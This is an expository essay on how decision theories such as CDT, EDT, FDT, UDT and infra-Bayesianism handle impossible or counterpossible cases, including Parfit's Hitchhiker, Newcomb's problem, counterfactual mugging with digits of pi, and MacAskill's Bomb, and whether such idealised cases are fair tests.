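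This is a problem in classical logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. The facts about Tom and the driver imply that he never reaches town. It follows that either he never reaches town or he pays, since an "or" statement is true if either half is. If we also suppose that he is in town, the first half is false, so he pays. The same steps prove that he refuses to pay. A driver who added "Tom is in town" to everything else she knew could therefore prove anything about him.

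Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, calls such a situation conditionally consistent, meaning that it can arise only for agents who would act in a certain way in it. Being in town is contradictory for Tom because only people who pay can be there. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, seeing the million is contradictory for anyone who would then take both boxes.

Leong rejected two quick repairs. The driver could ask what Tom would do if she made rare mistakes, since he could then reach town, but someone might cheat a fallible driver and still pay a perfect one. Or she could ask only whether Tom's being in town is consistent, and drive him if it is. This gives the right verdict but doesn't explain what about Tom makes his being in town inconsistent. The explanation can't be a resolution about how to act in that impossible situation, because all contradictory situations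 are logically equivalent, so someone who responded to situations themselves could have only one response to all of them.

### Inputs instead of situations

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong has the predictor simulate how the agent responds to an input that represents the inconsistent situation. Tom can't be in town, but his brain would still do something if it received the sights and sounds of being there. The construction has four steps:

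1. List the sequences of observations a traveller might make, such as "waiting in the desert, then arriving in town". Include the rules of the story among them, as if an oracle had told him that the driver is never wrong.
2. Let a fixed procedure, f, turn each sequence into a label, such as a number. If the sequence describes a consistent world for this traveller, the label stands for that world. If it doesn't, it is still a number.
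3. Let the traveller's decision procedure, d, turn each label into an act.
4. To predict what he would do in town, work out d(f(arriving in town)).

| | Traveller who pays | Tom, who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the "arriving in town" input | Pay | Refuse |
| Driver's prediction | He would pay | He would refuse |
| What happens | He gets a lift and pays | She leaves him in the desert |
| Is being in town consistent for him? | Yes | No |
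| Does he ever receive the input? | Yes | No |

Nothing in the right-hand column is contradictory. Every program does something with every input, even if it only crashes, and what Tom's program would do with this one is an ordinary fact about Tom. If he did receive the input, he could reasonably conclude that he had been wrong about the driver or about himself. Including the rules of the story in the input also works for people who would treat a perfect driver differently from a fallible one, because the two cases would give them different inputs.

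Leong concluded that it is meaningless to ask what an agent does in an impossible situation but meaningful to ask what it does given an impossible input. Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, thought the word "meaningless" was too strong, since anyone who can say what the agent does with the input has found a way to reason about the situation. Another reader thought the whole construction unnecessary, arguing that no possible world contains a traveller who gets a lift and doesn't pay, and that each traveller just discovers which kind of person he is. Leong replied that this still doesn't define what the driver predicts about the people she leaves behind.

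A harder problem is that many different inputs represent being in town. Suppose a traveller would pay the driver unless she bored him on the way. If she leaves him behind, there is no fact about whether the journey was boring, so her prediction depends on which journey she puts into the input. Leong conceded that the story then needs a fuller description. The concession is limited, because most travellers would do the same thing after any ordinary journey, but sometimes the question of what a traveller would do in town has no answer until somebody chooses the details of the journey.

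### Taking the agent out of the world

Nesov approached the same case from the traveller's side. Tom wants to compare paying with refusing, and the contradiction arises because the description of his world already contains Tom, and so already settles what he does. Nesov's remedy is to remove him before asking. Tom finds every place where his decision procedure appears, which here means his own head and the driver's model of him. He cuts all of these out, leaving a world with gaps in it:

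- If ___ is "pay", the driver takes the traveller to town. Otherwise she leaves him.
- If the traveller reaches town, he does ___.

He then puts the same candidate act into every gap. "Pay" leads to a lift and a loss of $1,000. "Refuse" leads to death in the desert, which Yudkowsky and Soares value at a loss of $1,000,000. Neither result is contradictory, because the description no longer includes Tom's refusal. If his act could depend on what he observes, he fills the gaps with policies instead of single acts.

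On this approach, perfect predictors are easy to handle, because an exact model of the agent is one more place where the agent appears. Nesov thought the difficulties come from imperfect predictors, such as one so much weaker than the agent that the agent can simulate it.

Finding the agent is the hard part. If Tom looks for everything equivalent to his decision procedure, he will find too much, because the procedure in fact outputs "no" and is therefore equivalent in value to every other "no" in the world, including one written on a scrap of paper. When he considers saying "yes", he would have to imagine every "no" turning into a "yes". Nesov called these matches spurious. He thought a search for the agent might not run into them under certain conditions, but admitted this was "a bit flimsy". Equivalence can also be too strict a test, because a driver could predict Tom well without a model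 that matches him exactly.

A more recent post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, replaces the search for equivalent procedures with a practical test. Two processes count as linked if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives those of the other, and if the agent could verify this link and gain by using it. For example, a calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer still counts as computing the same sums as a normal one. On this test, the driver's model of Tom is linked to him because it matches him on a whole range of questions. The scrap of paper matches him on only one, and Tom has no reason to think it would have read differently if he had been more honest. According to the post, an agent will often find no usable link and will then choose as CDT recommends.

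Leong had a different complaint about Nesov's method. Filling the gaps with "refuse" shows what happens to a traveller who refuses, but it doesn't identify the property of a real traveller that makes the driver leave him. The impossible input does identify that property, which is what the traveller would output if he received the input. The two proposals therefore complement each other, because the input defines what the driver predicts and filling the gaps lets the traveller compare his options.

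### Policies and the outputs of procedures

UDT already contained most of this, because its policies also cover inputs that an agent who follows them would never receive. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the relevant input is "arriving in town". A policy of paying on that input costs $1,000 and one of refusing costs $1,000,000, so an agent who follows UDT picks the first and pays when it arrives. This reasoning assumes only that Tom's policy specifies an action for being in town, not that he is there. Leong noticed the resemblance after rereading a description of UDT, and came to see his own contribution as examining a part of the theory that people usually overlook.

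However, if the agent is a deterministic program, it can pick only one policy. Supposing that it picks another means supposing that a calculation has a different result, which is also impossible.

If an FDT agent's decision procedure outputs "pay" on a given input, that output is logically necessary, so to consider "refuse" she has to reason about something logically impossible. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory theory of them as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

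They consider an agent who tries to avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision procedure, which is at least possible. This doesn't help, because the driver has predicted the procedure she really uses. For the prediction to change too, she must imagine that everyone who predicts her real procedure does so as if it had behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

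Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison works for an agent who is still deciding, because she doesn't yet know what her procedure will output, but it works less well for a driver who has finished her calculation and knows that "Tom pays" is false.

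An FDT agent who finds herself in town also reasons unusually. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this reasoning for transparent boxes, a case they consider equivalent to Parfit's Hitchhiker. In the traveller's case, she doesn't assume that she has arrived. She considers the procedure that runs when someone like her sees the town. The driver has modelled this procedure, and her own body may or may not be running it. If the procedure outputs "refuse", the driver leaves her behind and her body never runs it. If it outputs "pay", she lives, so it outputs "pay".

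Yudkowsky and Soares accuse CDT of relying on impossible suppositions of its own, since it imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake. They think this does more damage in a problem called Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's. Death tells Carl, a follower of CDT, that he is coming for him tomorrow. Carl can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Death predicts human behaviour perfectly and will be wherever Carl goes, so he should stay and save his money. But CDT holds Death's location fixed when it evaluates his options. If Carl expects to stay, Aleppo looks safer, and if he expects to flee, Damascus does. Joyce proposed that Carl settle on the probabilities at which he is indifferent, which are 50.05% for Damascus and 49.95% for Aleppo. If he counts the $1,000 he would save by staying as a gain, the two cities are then worth

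- Damascus: 0.4995 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $500,500
- Aleppo: 0.5005 × $1,000,000 = $500,500.

Now someone offers Carl, for a dollar, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Choosing a city by tossing it would give him an even chance of survival. CDT values this at 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000, which is also $500,500, so he won't pay the dollar. Yet he believes that he is certain to die without the coin and has an even chance of living with it. This is a stronger objection than the one from Newcomb's problem, where Carl can at least say that the predictor rewards irrationality. He can't say that here, because nobody is rewarding irrationality and the bargain he turns down is excellent by his own beliefs.

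Defenders of CDT and FDT can't object to impossible suppositions as such, because both theories require them. CDT requires supposing that a perfect predictor errs, and FDT requires supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have. The two sides disagree about which connections to keep when supposing something impossible.

Leong wanted a theory that never does this. The phrase "if my procedure had output 'refuse'" would be shorthand for a consistent world containing a different but similar traveller and a driver who has modelled that traveller correctly. An agent can choose among such worlds only if she doesn't know everything, because a complete description of her and her surroundings is consistent with only one act. If she knows too much, Leong has her erase some of it. A traveller who has arrived in town forgets that she is there and what she will do. Two consistent possibilities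 then remain, one in which she arrives and pays and one in which she dies in the desert, and she prefers the first.

It is hard to decide how much the agent should forget. In one of Leong's examples, people who take one transparent box will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and people who take both will later choose between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets everything about how she decides, she can't tell how much taking both boxes is worth, because some people who take both would go on to choose nothing. Leong's solution is to compare policies that cover all three choices. He leaves open how similar the imagined person must be to the real one, and he still needs the impossible input to define what the predictor predicts about people who take both boxes.

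### Paying the agent to prove the predictor wrong

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, described Newcomb's problem on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a difficulty for classical decision theory. She thinks all these attempts start in the wrong place, because they begin with an objective description of the world and try to derive from it what would happen if the agent acted differently. In her view, nobody has found a rigorous way to do this that handles all the standard cases, so the instruction to believe that the predictor would be right whatever the agent did is not well defined. From an outsider's point of view, "Omega makes a mistake" has probability zero, and nothing follows from conditioning on it.

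Her alternative belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents who can't describe their environment completely. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent leaves some possibilities without a probability. It judges each policy by the worst of these, as if an opponent had chosen among them. Kosoy calls this opponent Murphy, after Murphy's law. To represent a predictor, she lets Murphy make the prediction and promises the agent a huge reward if its own act ever proves the prediction wrong. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids wrong guesses that the agent could expose. The agent therefore behaves as if it believed the predictor was infallible, without having to believe it.

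Kosoy worked this out for a repeated version of counterfactual mugging in which the prize is 1, the payment is 0.1, and the reward for exposing a wrong guess is 2. Each round begins with a fair coin toss, and the agent's average winnings are:

| Agent's policy | Murphy guesses "pays" | Murphy guesses "refuses" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Refuse when asked | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

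Murphy guesses correctly in both rows, and the agent pays because 0.45 is better than nothing.

Parfit's Hitchhiker is harder. If Murphy guesses that an honest traveller would refuse to pay, the driver leaves her in the desert, where nothing she does can expose the mistake. Her worst case is then death whether or not she would have paid, so she has no reason to be honest. Even if the driver accidentally gave one traveller in a million a lift, the reward for proving Murphy wrong would have to be about a trillion dollars to make Murphy guess correctly. *Belief functions and decision theory*, a technical account of the theory, therefore makes the reward infinite and calls it Nirvana. It also allows probabilities that are above zero but smaller than any positive real number. If every traveller has at least such a probability of being in town, the infinite reward is enough to make Murphy guess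 correctly, and the traveller pays. So the theory handles situations that cannot occur only by giving them a probability above zero.

One reader objected that Newcomb's problem already specifies what happens if Omega is wrong. Someone who takes one box and finds it empty gets nothing, so giving her an infinite reward changes the problem. Kosoy answered that one should judge the agent by what it does. In a repeated Newcomb problem, it learns to take one box and collects the larger prize, whatever it believes about Omega's mistakes. The reader eventually accepted a version in which a third person offers a billion dollars to anyone who proves Omega wrong, but never has to pay because Omega is perfect.

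Someone else asked why the agent should assume the worst. Kosoy agreed that an agent that assumed the best, and expected an infinite penalty for proving the predictor wrong, would make the same choices in Newcomb's problem. But she prefers pessimism because it guarantees that, if the world has one of the properties the agent can represent, the agent will eventually do at least as well as that property allows in the worst case.

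Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple agent of this kind and gave it a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chose a probability, p, of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy R read this policy and predicted one-boxing with probability

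p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R).

A perfect predictor therefore predicts one-boxing with probability p, as in the rule Aaronson proposed for people who toss coins. Raising p by d adds $10 × (2R − 1) × d to the expected contents of the opaque box and costs the agent $1 × d, so one-boxing is better when R is above 0.55. The agent made the best choice at every accuracy tested.

This shows that the calculation can run on a computer, but not much more. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and they acknowledge that EDT also recommends taking one box here. Their formula gives the predictor a definite forecast for every policy, and the agent never sees that forecast, so no policy leads to a contradiction. A much better test would use an agent that had to discover from experience that a driver could read its policy.

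### Outcomes that nobody could foresee

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* distinguishes "straight" predictors, who foresee what will happen, from "counterfactual" ones, who also know what someone would have done in a situation that may never arise. The driver is a counterfactual predictor. So is the first player in the Ultimatum Game, who proposes how to split some money with a second player. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. The first player predicts that the second would reject a greedy offer, so she makes a fair one, and the greedy offer never happens. Game theorists have therefore long had to think about such predictions.

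The usual method is backward induction, which means working out the last player's best move first and then reasoning back to the start. In the following game, Peter decides whether to trust Mary, and Mary then decides whether to repay him.

| Course of play | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter does not trust Mary | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts her and she repays him | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts her and she cheats | −1 | 2 |

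If Mary gets to move, she does better by cheating. Peter foresees this and doesn't trust her, so both get nothing. Peter is in the driver's position and Mary in Tom's.

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, analyse what happens if all the players reason like one-boxers. Each of them assumes that the others have foreseen the actual outcome, and would have foreseen any other outcome that she had chosen instead. Possible outcomes drop out according to two principles:

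1. Delete an outcome if a player on the way to it, foreseeing it, could turn off onto another branch where every remaining outcome is better for him.
2. If every remaining outcome on one branch is better for the player whose turn it is than every remaining outcome elsewhere, he takes that branch.

In the game above, Peter would get −1 if Mary cheated. If he foresaw this, he could refuse to trust her and get 0, and she would have no chance to cheat. A prediction cannot be correct if it would lead people to prevent the predicted outcome, so the first principle rules out cheating. If Peter trusts Mary, the only outcome left is that she repays him and he gets 1. This is better than 0, so by the second principle he trusts her, and she repays him.

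Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy prove that this procedure always leaves exactly one outcome and that this outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. The proofs cover finite games without chance moves in which the players take turns, know all the earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. They therefore don't cover counterfactual mugging, which starts with a coin toss. The outcome need not be better for everyone than the result of backward induction. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) presents a companion theory for games in which the players choose without seeing each other's moves. Under that theory a game may have no solution, but any solution is unique and Pareto optimal.

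Unlike backward induction, this theory does not require an account of what Mary would do after an act of trust that Peter could not make. In the game Take-or-Leave, a referee adds a dollar at a time to a pot, and two players take turns choosing whether to take the pot and end the game or leave it. Backward induction implies that the first player should take the first dollar, because a rational player would take the pot on the last turn, so the other should take it on the turn before, and so on. But this argument depends on what rational players would do on later turns, which they never reach if the argument is right.

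Robert Aumann held that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction, and Robert Stalnaker denied it. According to Fourny and colleagues, Joseph Halpern showed that each was right under a different reading of "if a player reached this turn, she would act rationally". On one reading, the sentence means only that either she doesn't reach the turn or she acts rationally there. It is then automatically true of any turn that nobody reaches, just as "if Tom is in town, he pays" was for Tom. On the other reading, it is a claim about what she would do if she did reach the turn.

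Dupuy's advice, as Fourny reports it, is never to do something that other people would have made impossible if they had foreseen it. This gives Tom a reason to become honest while he is still in the desert. The advice won't persuade a follower of CDT who is already in town, because she can physically walk away from the driver and gains $1,000 by doing so. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy don't claim otherwise, since they regard one-boxers and two-boxers as rational in different ways. They have worked out the consequences of the one-boxer's reasoning, but this doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt it.

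### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

In counterfactual mugging, Omega could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Omega tells Alice that the millionth digit of pi is even and asks her for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone it predicted would pay if the digit were even. Before calculating the digit, Alice gives each possibility a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. By the time she has to decide whether to pay, she has calculated the digit herself. If it is even, the case in which she would have received $10,000 is logically impossible.

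*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post, argues for paying even so. An AI has to write a program that will face Omega. The program will be able to calculate the digit, but the AI isn't. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or rejecting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi should accept. If it also wants to act as it would have wanted its successor to act, it has to pay when it meets Omega itself, even after proving that the digit is even. To do so, it would need a fixed prior over mathematical statements and would have to keep caring about worlds it knows to be contradictory.

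A reader objected that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what Alice would have done if it had been even and she had checked, but a correct check would have shown that it was odd. The post's writer suggested that Omega compare proofs of "if it is even, Alice pays" and "if it is even, Alice refuses", and believe the statement with the shorter proof. Both have proofs when the digit is odd, because anything follows from a false mathematical claim. If Alice's program is simple and pays whenever someone tells it that the digit is even, the first proof will be short, while any proof of the second will probably require a long calculation of pi.

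This rule fails if the mathematical fact is easy to prove. Both statements then have short proofs that use the contradiction, and Alice could lose the money through no fault of her own. The writer responded that an easy fact may not be a fair substitute for a coin. Nobody would have agreed in advance to pay in a bet on whether 1 equals 1, because anyone can already see the answer.

In *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, Leong defines the prediction as he did for the hitchhiker. Omega gives Alice's decision procedure an input that represents an even digit and sees whether the procedure pays. He also argues that the digit differs from the coin less than it seems to. In a deterministic universe, the coin could not have landed any other way either. Alice is uncertain about the coin because she lacks information, and about the digit because she lacks computing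 power. He accepts that a difference remains, because two consistent worlds can fit what she knows about the coin, but only one value of the digit is consistent with the mathematics.

His argument for paying uses a symmetrical game in which Omega asks for $100 whether the digit is odd or even, and pays $10,000 if Alice would also have paid in the other case. If she always pays, she gains $9,900 whatever the digit is, and if she never pays, she gets nothing. This is a good reason to pay in the symmetrical game, because paying makes Alice richer in the world she is actually in. But as one reader pointed out, it doesn't carry over to Omega's original game, where paying makes her $100 poorer in the only consistent world.

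The same reader suggested replacing the predictor with an opponent in a card game. Alice gets a high or a low card and does best if Bob thinks it is low. When it is low, she could show it to him. But if she always did that, Bob would know that a hidden card was high, so her best policy is never to show her card. If a computer deals by a fixed calculation that neither of them can predict, the card she didn't get is as impossible as the other digit. Yet nobody finds the game puzzling, because Bob only needs to know her policy.

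Even if the prediction is well defined, Alice still has to decide how much weight the impossible case deserves. If her prior for an odd digit is q, a policy of paying is worthwhile when

q × $10,000 > (1 − q) × $100,

or when q is above about 1%. A person who hasn't done the calculation gives it 50%, and a person who has done it gives it practically nothing. The question is which of these probabilities should govern her policy.

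Nesov thought she should probably not pay. In UDT, an agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. It learns only where it is in that collection when it observes something such as "the coin landed tails", but a mathematical discovery gives it information about the collection itself, such as which worlds belong there. That changes the value of every policy, so the usual reason for ignoring what one has learned no longer applies. He admitted he did not know how an agent should weigh its earlier view against its later one.

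Another participant saw no difference in principle between the two kinds of ignorance. If someone can open a safe only after solving a mathematical problem, then until she solves it, her ignorance of the safe's contents, an ordinary physical fact, feels exactly like her ignorance of the solution. That is true, but Nesov's point was about what happens after she finds out.

The prior also depends on how Omega chose the question. Omega's intentions don't affect the result of a fair coin toss. But if Omega picked the millionth digit after working out that it was even, Alice should not have given the odd case 50%, just as she should not give 50% to heads on a coin that Omega placed on the table tails up.

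In Kosoy's theory, whether an agent pays depends on what it can calculate. A digit it can't calculate looks the same to it as a coin toss, so it learns to pay in both cases. When its policy takes effect depends on the computing power of its basic learning process, not on any extra computer it can consult later. Two agents that have both just proved that the digit is even could therefore disagree about whether to pay, if only one of them was unable to calculate it when settling on a policy.

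## Whether decision theories should be judged on impossible cases

Nobody will ever have to decide whether to pay Omega over a digit of pi. *Is Omega Impossible?* argues that if Omega is nearly impossible, problems about Omega are nearly useless. A reader replied that these problems are idealised tests, not preparation for meeting Omega. They help find the strengths and weaknesses of formal theories, especially where agents have to reason about themselves or each other.

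### What idealised cases are for

An idealised case can isolate one principle from everything that usually comes with it. In *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, the LessWrong user TimS (2012) used an example from legal teaching. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside, and Charlie dies. Bob threw salt over his shoulder, sincerely believing that this would protect everyone in the house. Under the Model Penal Code, an American model for criminal statutes, a person kills knowingly only if he is aware that death is practically certain, so Bob did not kill knowingly. No jury would believe Bob, but raising that objection changes the subject from what "knowingly" means to what juries would believe. TimS thought that people may change the subject as long as they notice it and can justify it.

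Newcomb's problem is meant to isolate the question of whether an act can be worth choosing for what it indicates, when it has no effect on the thing indicated. Making Omega a perfect predictor keeps people on that question. A reader of *Is Omega Impossible?* said that if Omega could be wrong, people announce that they would trick it. He compared them to someone who, when asked whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, says he always carries a grenade and would blow up the track.

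Another reader wanted to know whether a rule fails in extreme cases, and thought this mattered most for an algorithm that might one day determine the future of the universe. Programmers test software on empty files for a similar reason. People who asked what EDT recommends in extreme cases have already found one real fault. EDT defines no value for an act of probability zero, and this problem can also arise with an ordinary, fallible predictor.

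The predictor probably does not have to be perfect for any of this. One reader argued that mathematicians study the simplest thing that embodies a principle, and that a chance of error would only be a distraction. The post's writer had learned from the replies that Omega needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. The writer therefore thought that perfection was the distraction, and that a predictor somebody could build would make a better test. The writer's argument is stronger, because allowing for an accuracy of R takes one extra line of algebra, while perfection introduces outcomes of probability zero, which raise further difficulties.

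### Reasons for distrust

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2014), gave a reason for ignoring far-fetched questions, such as where people would buy steaks if they shopped only at stores whose names begin with Q. Planning for an unlikely situation takes about as much effort as planning for a likely one, but the expected benefit is smaller. Caplan found this conclusion awkward because he often proposes remote hypotheticals himself. By the same reasoning, if a decision theory gave good advice in every case anyone will ever face, it wouldn't matter that it failed when Omega was perfect.

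That is a good defence of a rule of thumb. Decision theorists usually claim more, namely that their theory describes rational choice in general. In another post on Econlib (2014), Caplan quoted the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argued that a hypothetical case can refute a general principle and that refusing to think about the premises is no reply. Applied to a decision theory, the argument has this form:

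1. If the theory is true, it gives the right answer in every possible case.
2. In case C, it gives the wrong answer.
3. So the theory is false.

C must have a consistent description, but it never has to happen and may even break the laws of physics. The case of a traveller who never pays but has been driven to town by a driver who predicts perfectly is contradictory, so a theory can't give the wrong answer in it. Huemer's argument therefore supports testing theories on unrealistic or physically impossible cases, but not on contradictory ones.

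Some people refuse hypotheticals because they distrust whoever is asking. Readers of *Please Don’t Fight the Hypothetical* complained of questions with the conclusion built in, such as whether it would be right to have a gun if that were the only way to kill Hitler. Others objected to the certainty that hypotheticals require. One had taken a "moral compass" quiz of about a hundred trolley problems. In one, the only way to save five children from a fire was to stab a fireman so that his falling body would cushion theirs. The reader could not imagine being more than 1% confident in such a plan, and thought a morality without room for self-doubt leads to horrible outcomes. Another reader noted that even trusting Omega to tell the truth requires an unreasonable state of belief.

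People who distrust the set-up in this way may be answering a different question from the one asked, so their answers are weak evidence about which theory is right. One reader suggested replacing "What do you choose?" with "Which choice maximises expected monetary gain?" This would help with many puzzles, but not with Newcomb's problem, because EDT and CDT disagree about which choice maximises it.

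A further objection is that unrealistic cases are where people's ordinary habits of judgement should be expected to fail. Ahmed's remark that Newcomb's problem is "science-fictional", which Neal quotes, fits this objection. Ahmed was writing about a predictor that is right 90% of the time, so his remark applies even to an imperfect predictor. He still thinks the disagreement between EDT and CDT matters, because he believes it extends to choices that real people could face. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives a million dollars if and only if the other leaves it. If Alice thinks Bob is at least 50.05% likely to do whatever she does, then according to EDT leaving the money is at least as good as taking it, while according to CDT taking it is always better. People often expect others to choose as they do. Ahmed's bets about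 the past require even less, since the person betting only has to believe in determinism.

He also thinks that EDT is simpler because it doesn't use causal information, and so should be preferred unless CDT gives better advice in some case. He would not mind setting Newcomb's problem aside. Neal disagrees about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where he thinks CDT gives the right advice. He thinks the dilemma resembles the case in which Omega makes one prediction for all of Toronto.

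Unreliable intuitions about strange cases weaken only the arguments that rely on them, such as the argument that EDT must be right because one-boxing seems obviously sensible. Strange cases can also show that a formula divides by zero or that a theory gives two incompatible instructions, which we can check without any intuition about Omega.

*Is Omega Impossible?* also warns that an AI that accepts Omega at face value might accept a con artist as a god, and that it will meet far more fake Omegas than real ones. Someone replied that nobody was proposing to build an AI that could not recognise a con artist. The reply is fair, since a problem that stipulates Omega's honesty tests how an agent chooses given its beliefs, and an agent can pass while distrusting anyone who claims Omega's powers in real life. But a gullible agent can also pass, so designers who relied on Omega problems alone would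 not discover that it was gullible.

### Which problems are fair

A reader of TimS's post pointed out that any decision theory will fail against an Omega that punishes people for following that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on "fair" problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate, and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in that problem, not on how she decides.

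Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate an unfair problem with "alphabetical decision theory", the rule to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make everyone who follows this rule rich, but that would not make the rule sensible. Causal theorists say that Newcomb's problem similarly rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, whether she follows EDT, FDT or a superstition.

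Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Payoffs depend only on acts, yet Fiona always loses and followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think Fiona's result should be compared with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a game against a copy of Carl. They do not know how to find such a counterpart for every unfair problem.

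In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his criticisms from refereeing the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal. He asks what it means for the outcome of a fair problem to "depend" on behaviour. If it means that the behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT on fair problems. If it means that the outcome would change if the agent acted differently, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings also depend on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thought it was tailored to FDT.

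His own counterexample, Procreation, has the same structure as the game with Fiona's copy. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. A man who follows CDT has no children and is happier, but this comparison assumes that his father also followed FDT. If each father had followed the same theory as his son, the man who follows CDT would probably not exist.

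MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that saying FDT outperforms CDT in the standard cases begs the question. Followers of CDT believe that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and the two sides disagree about which theory calculates expected utility correctly. The version with transparent boxes shows how much the comparison depends on the method of scoring. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and compare people who always take one box with people who always take both.

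| | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| Those who see the million | $1,000,000 (99 in 100) | $1,001,000 (1 in 100) |
| Those who see an empty box | $0 (1 in 100) | $1,000 (99 in 100) |
| Average winnings | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers do better in each situation, but one-boxers are ninety times richer on average. Schwarz prefers to compare people who face the same situation, however they came to face it, though he accepts that he can't prove this is the better test. With a perfect predictor, the comparison would be impossible, because no one-boxer would see an empty box and no two-boxer would see the million. A reader therefore objected that nearly all the cases in which FDT does worse are logically impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors. This answers the charge of impossibility, but the reader had also pointed out that, with fallible predictors,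 the situations that favour CDT are the less likely ones.

### A bomb in the box

MacAskill's best-known counterexample also avoids the charge of impossibility, because its predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Alice, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The predictor, now long dead, simulated Alice and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box.

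Under FDT, Alice should take the left box, because if her decision procedure had that output, there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

Abram Demski, a defender of theories like FDT, replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that taking the left box is best given the problem's stated probabilities. If Alice values her life at $10 million, a policy of taking the left box costs her an average of 10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000, or 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100. Demski compared her to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and complains that it was a bad bet.

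MacAskill doubted that anyone should judge choices by a prior. If Alice used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches and has since found that she prefers hummus, she should obviously order hummus. Demski agreed, but pointed out that the best policy by her prior was also to order whichever she turned out to like. Her prior and her current beliefs support different choices only in cases like Bomb, where what she would do after seeing something affects whether she sees it.

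Demski's general rule is that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way for agents to get into it, and should judge them by how they do over the whole process. This also makes fairness easier to define. One can draw the process as a single-player game tree, with Omega's model of the player as another point where her policy is applied. Payoffs then depend only on moves and chance, so the tree cannot represent a punishment for following a particular theory. Demski conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares should have included a model like this.

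The model provides the definition of fairness that was said to be missing, at least for problems with one player and no uncertainty about mathematics, but it doesn't show that Alice should take the left box. MacAskill can accept that it is good to be the sort of person who would take it and still hold that taking it is wrong once the bomb is there. Demski's best reply is that if followers of CDT and EDT could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own, while followers of FDT would keep theirs. This is a real difference between the theories, but it doesn't address MacAskill's objection, which is about the act rather than the choice of procedure.

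Another commenter noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated Alice sees. If the simulated Alice sees no bomb, she will take the left box. The real Alice does see a bomb, so she can conclude that the predictor has made its one mistake in a trillion trillion, and UDT recommends the right box. UDT recommends the left box only if the simulated Alice sees the bomb too.

### Relaxing the impossible feature

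Schwarz and MacAskill both avoid relying on a perfect predictor by giving the predictors in their examples a small chance of error. Any verdict drawn from an impossible case can be tested in the same way, by checking whether it still holds under every reasonable slight change that makes the case possible. *A note on hypotheticals* (Goetz 2009) sets a similar standard, that a solution to a hypothetical is useful only if it also solves the original problem when mapped back to it.

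A relaxed version of a case should still test what the original was meant to test. A reader of *Is Omega Impossible?* wrote a computer game in which Omega was never wrong, but only because the program filled the box after the player had chosen. This dropped the condition that the choice can't affect the contents, and without that condition EDT and CDT don't disagree.

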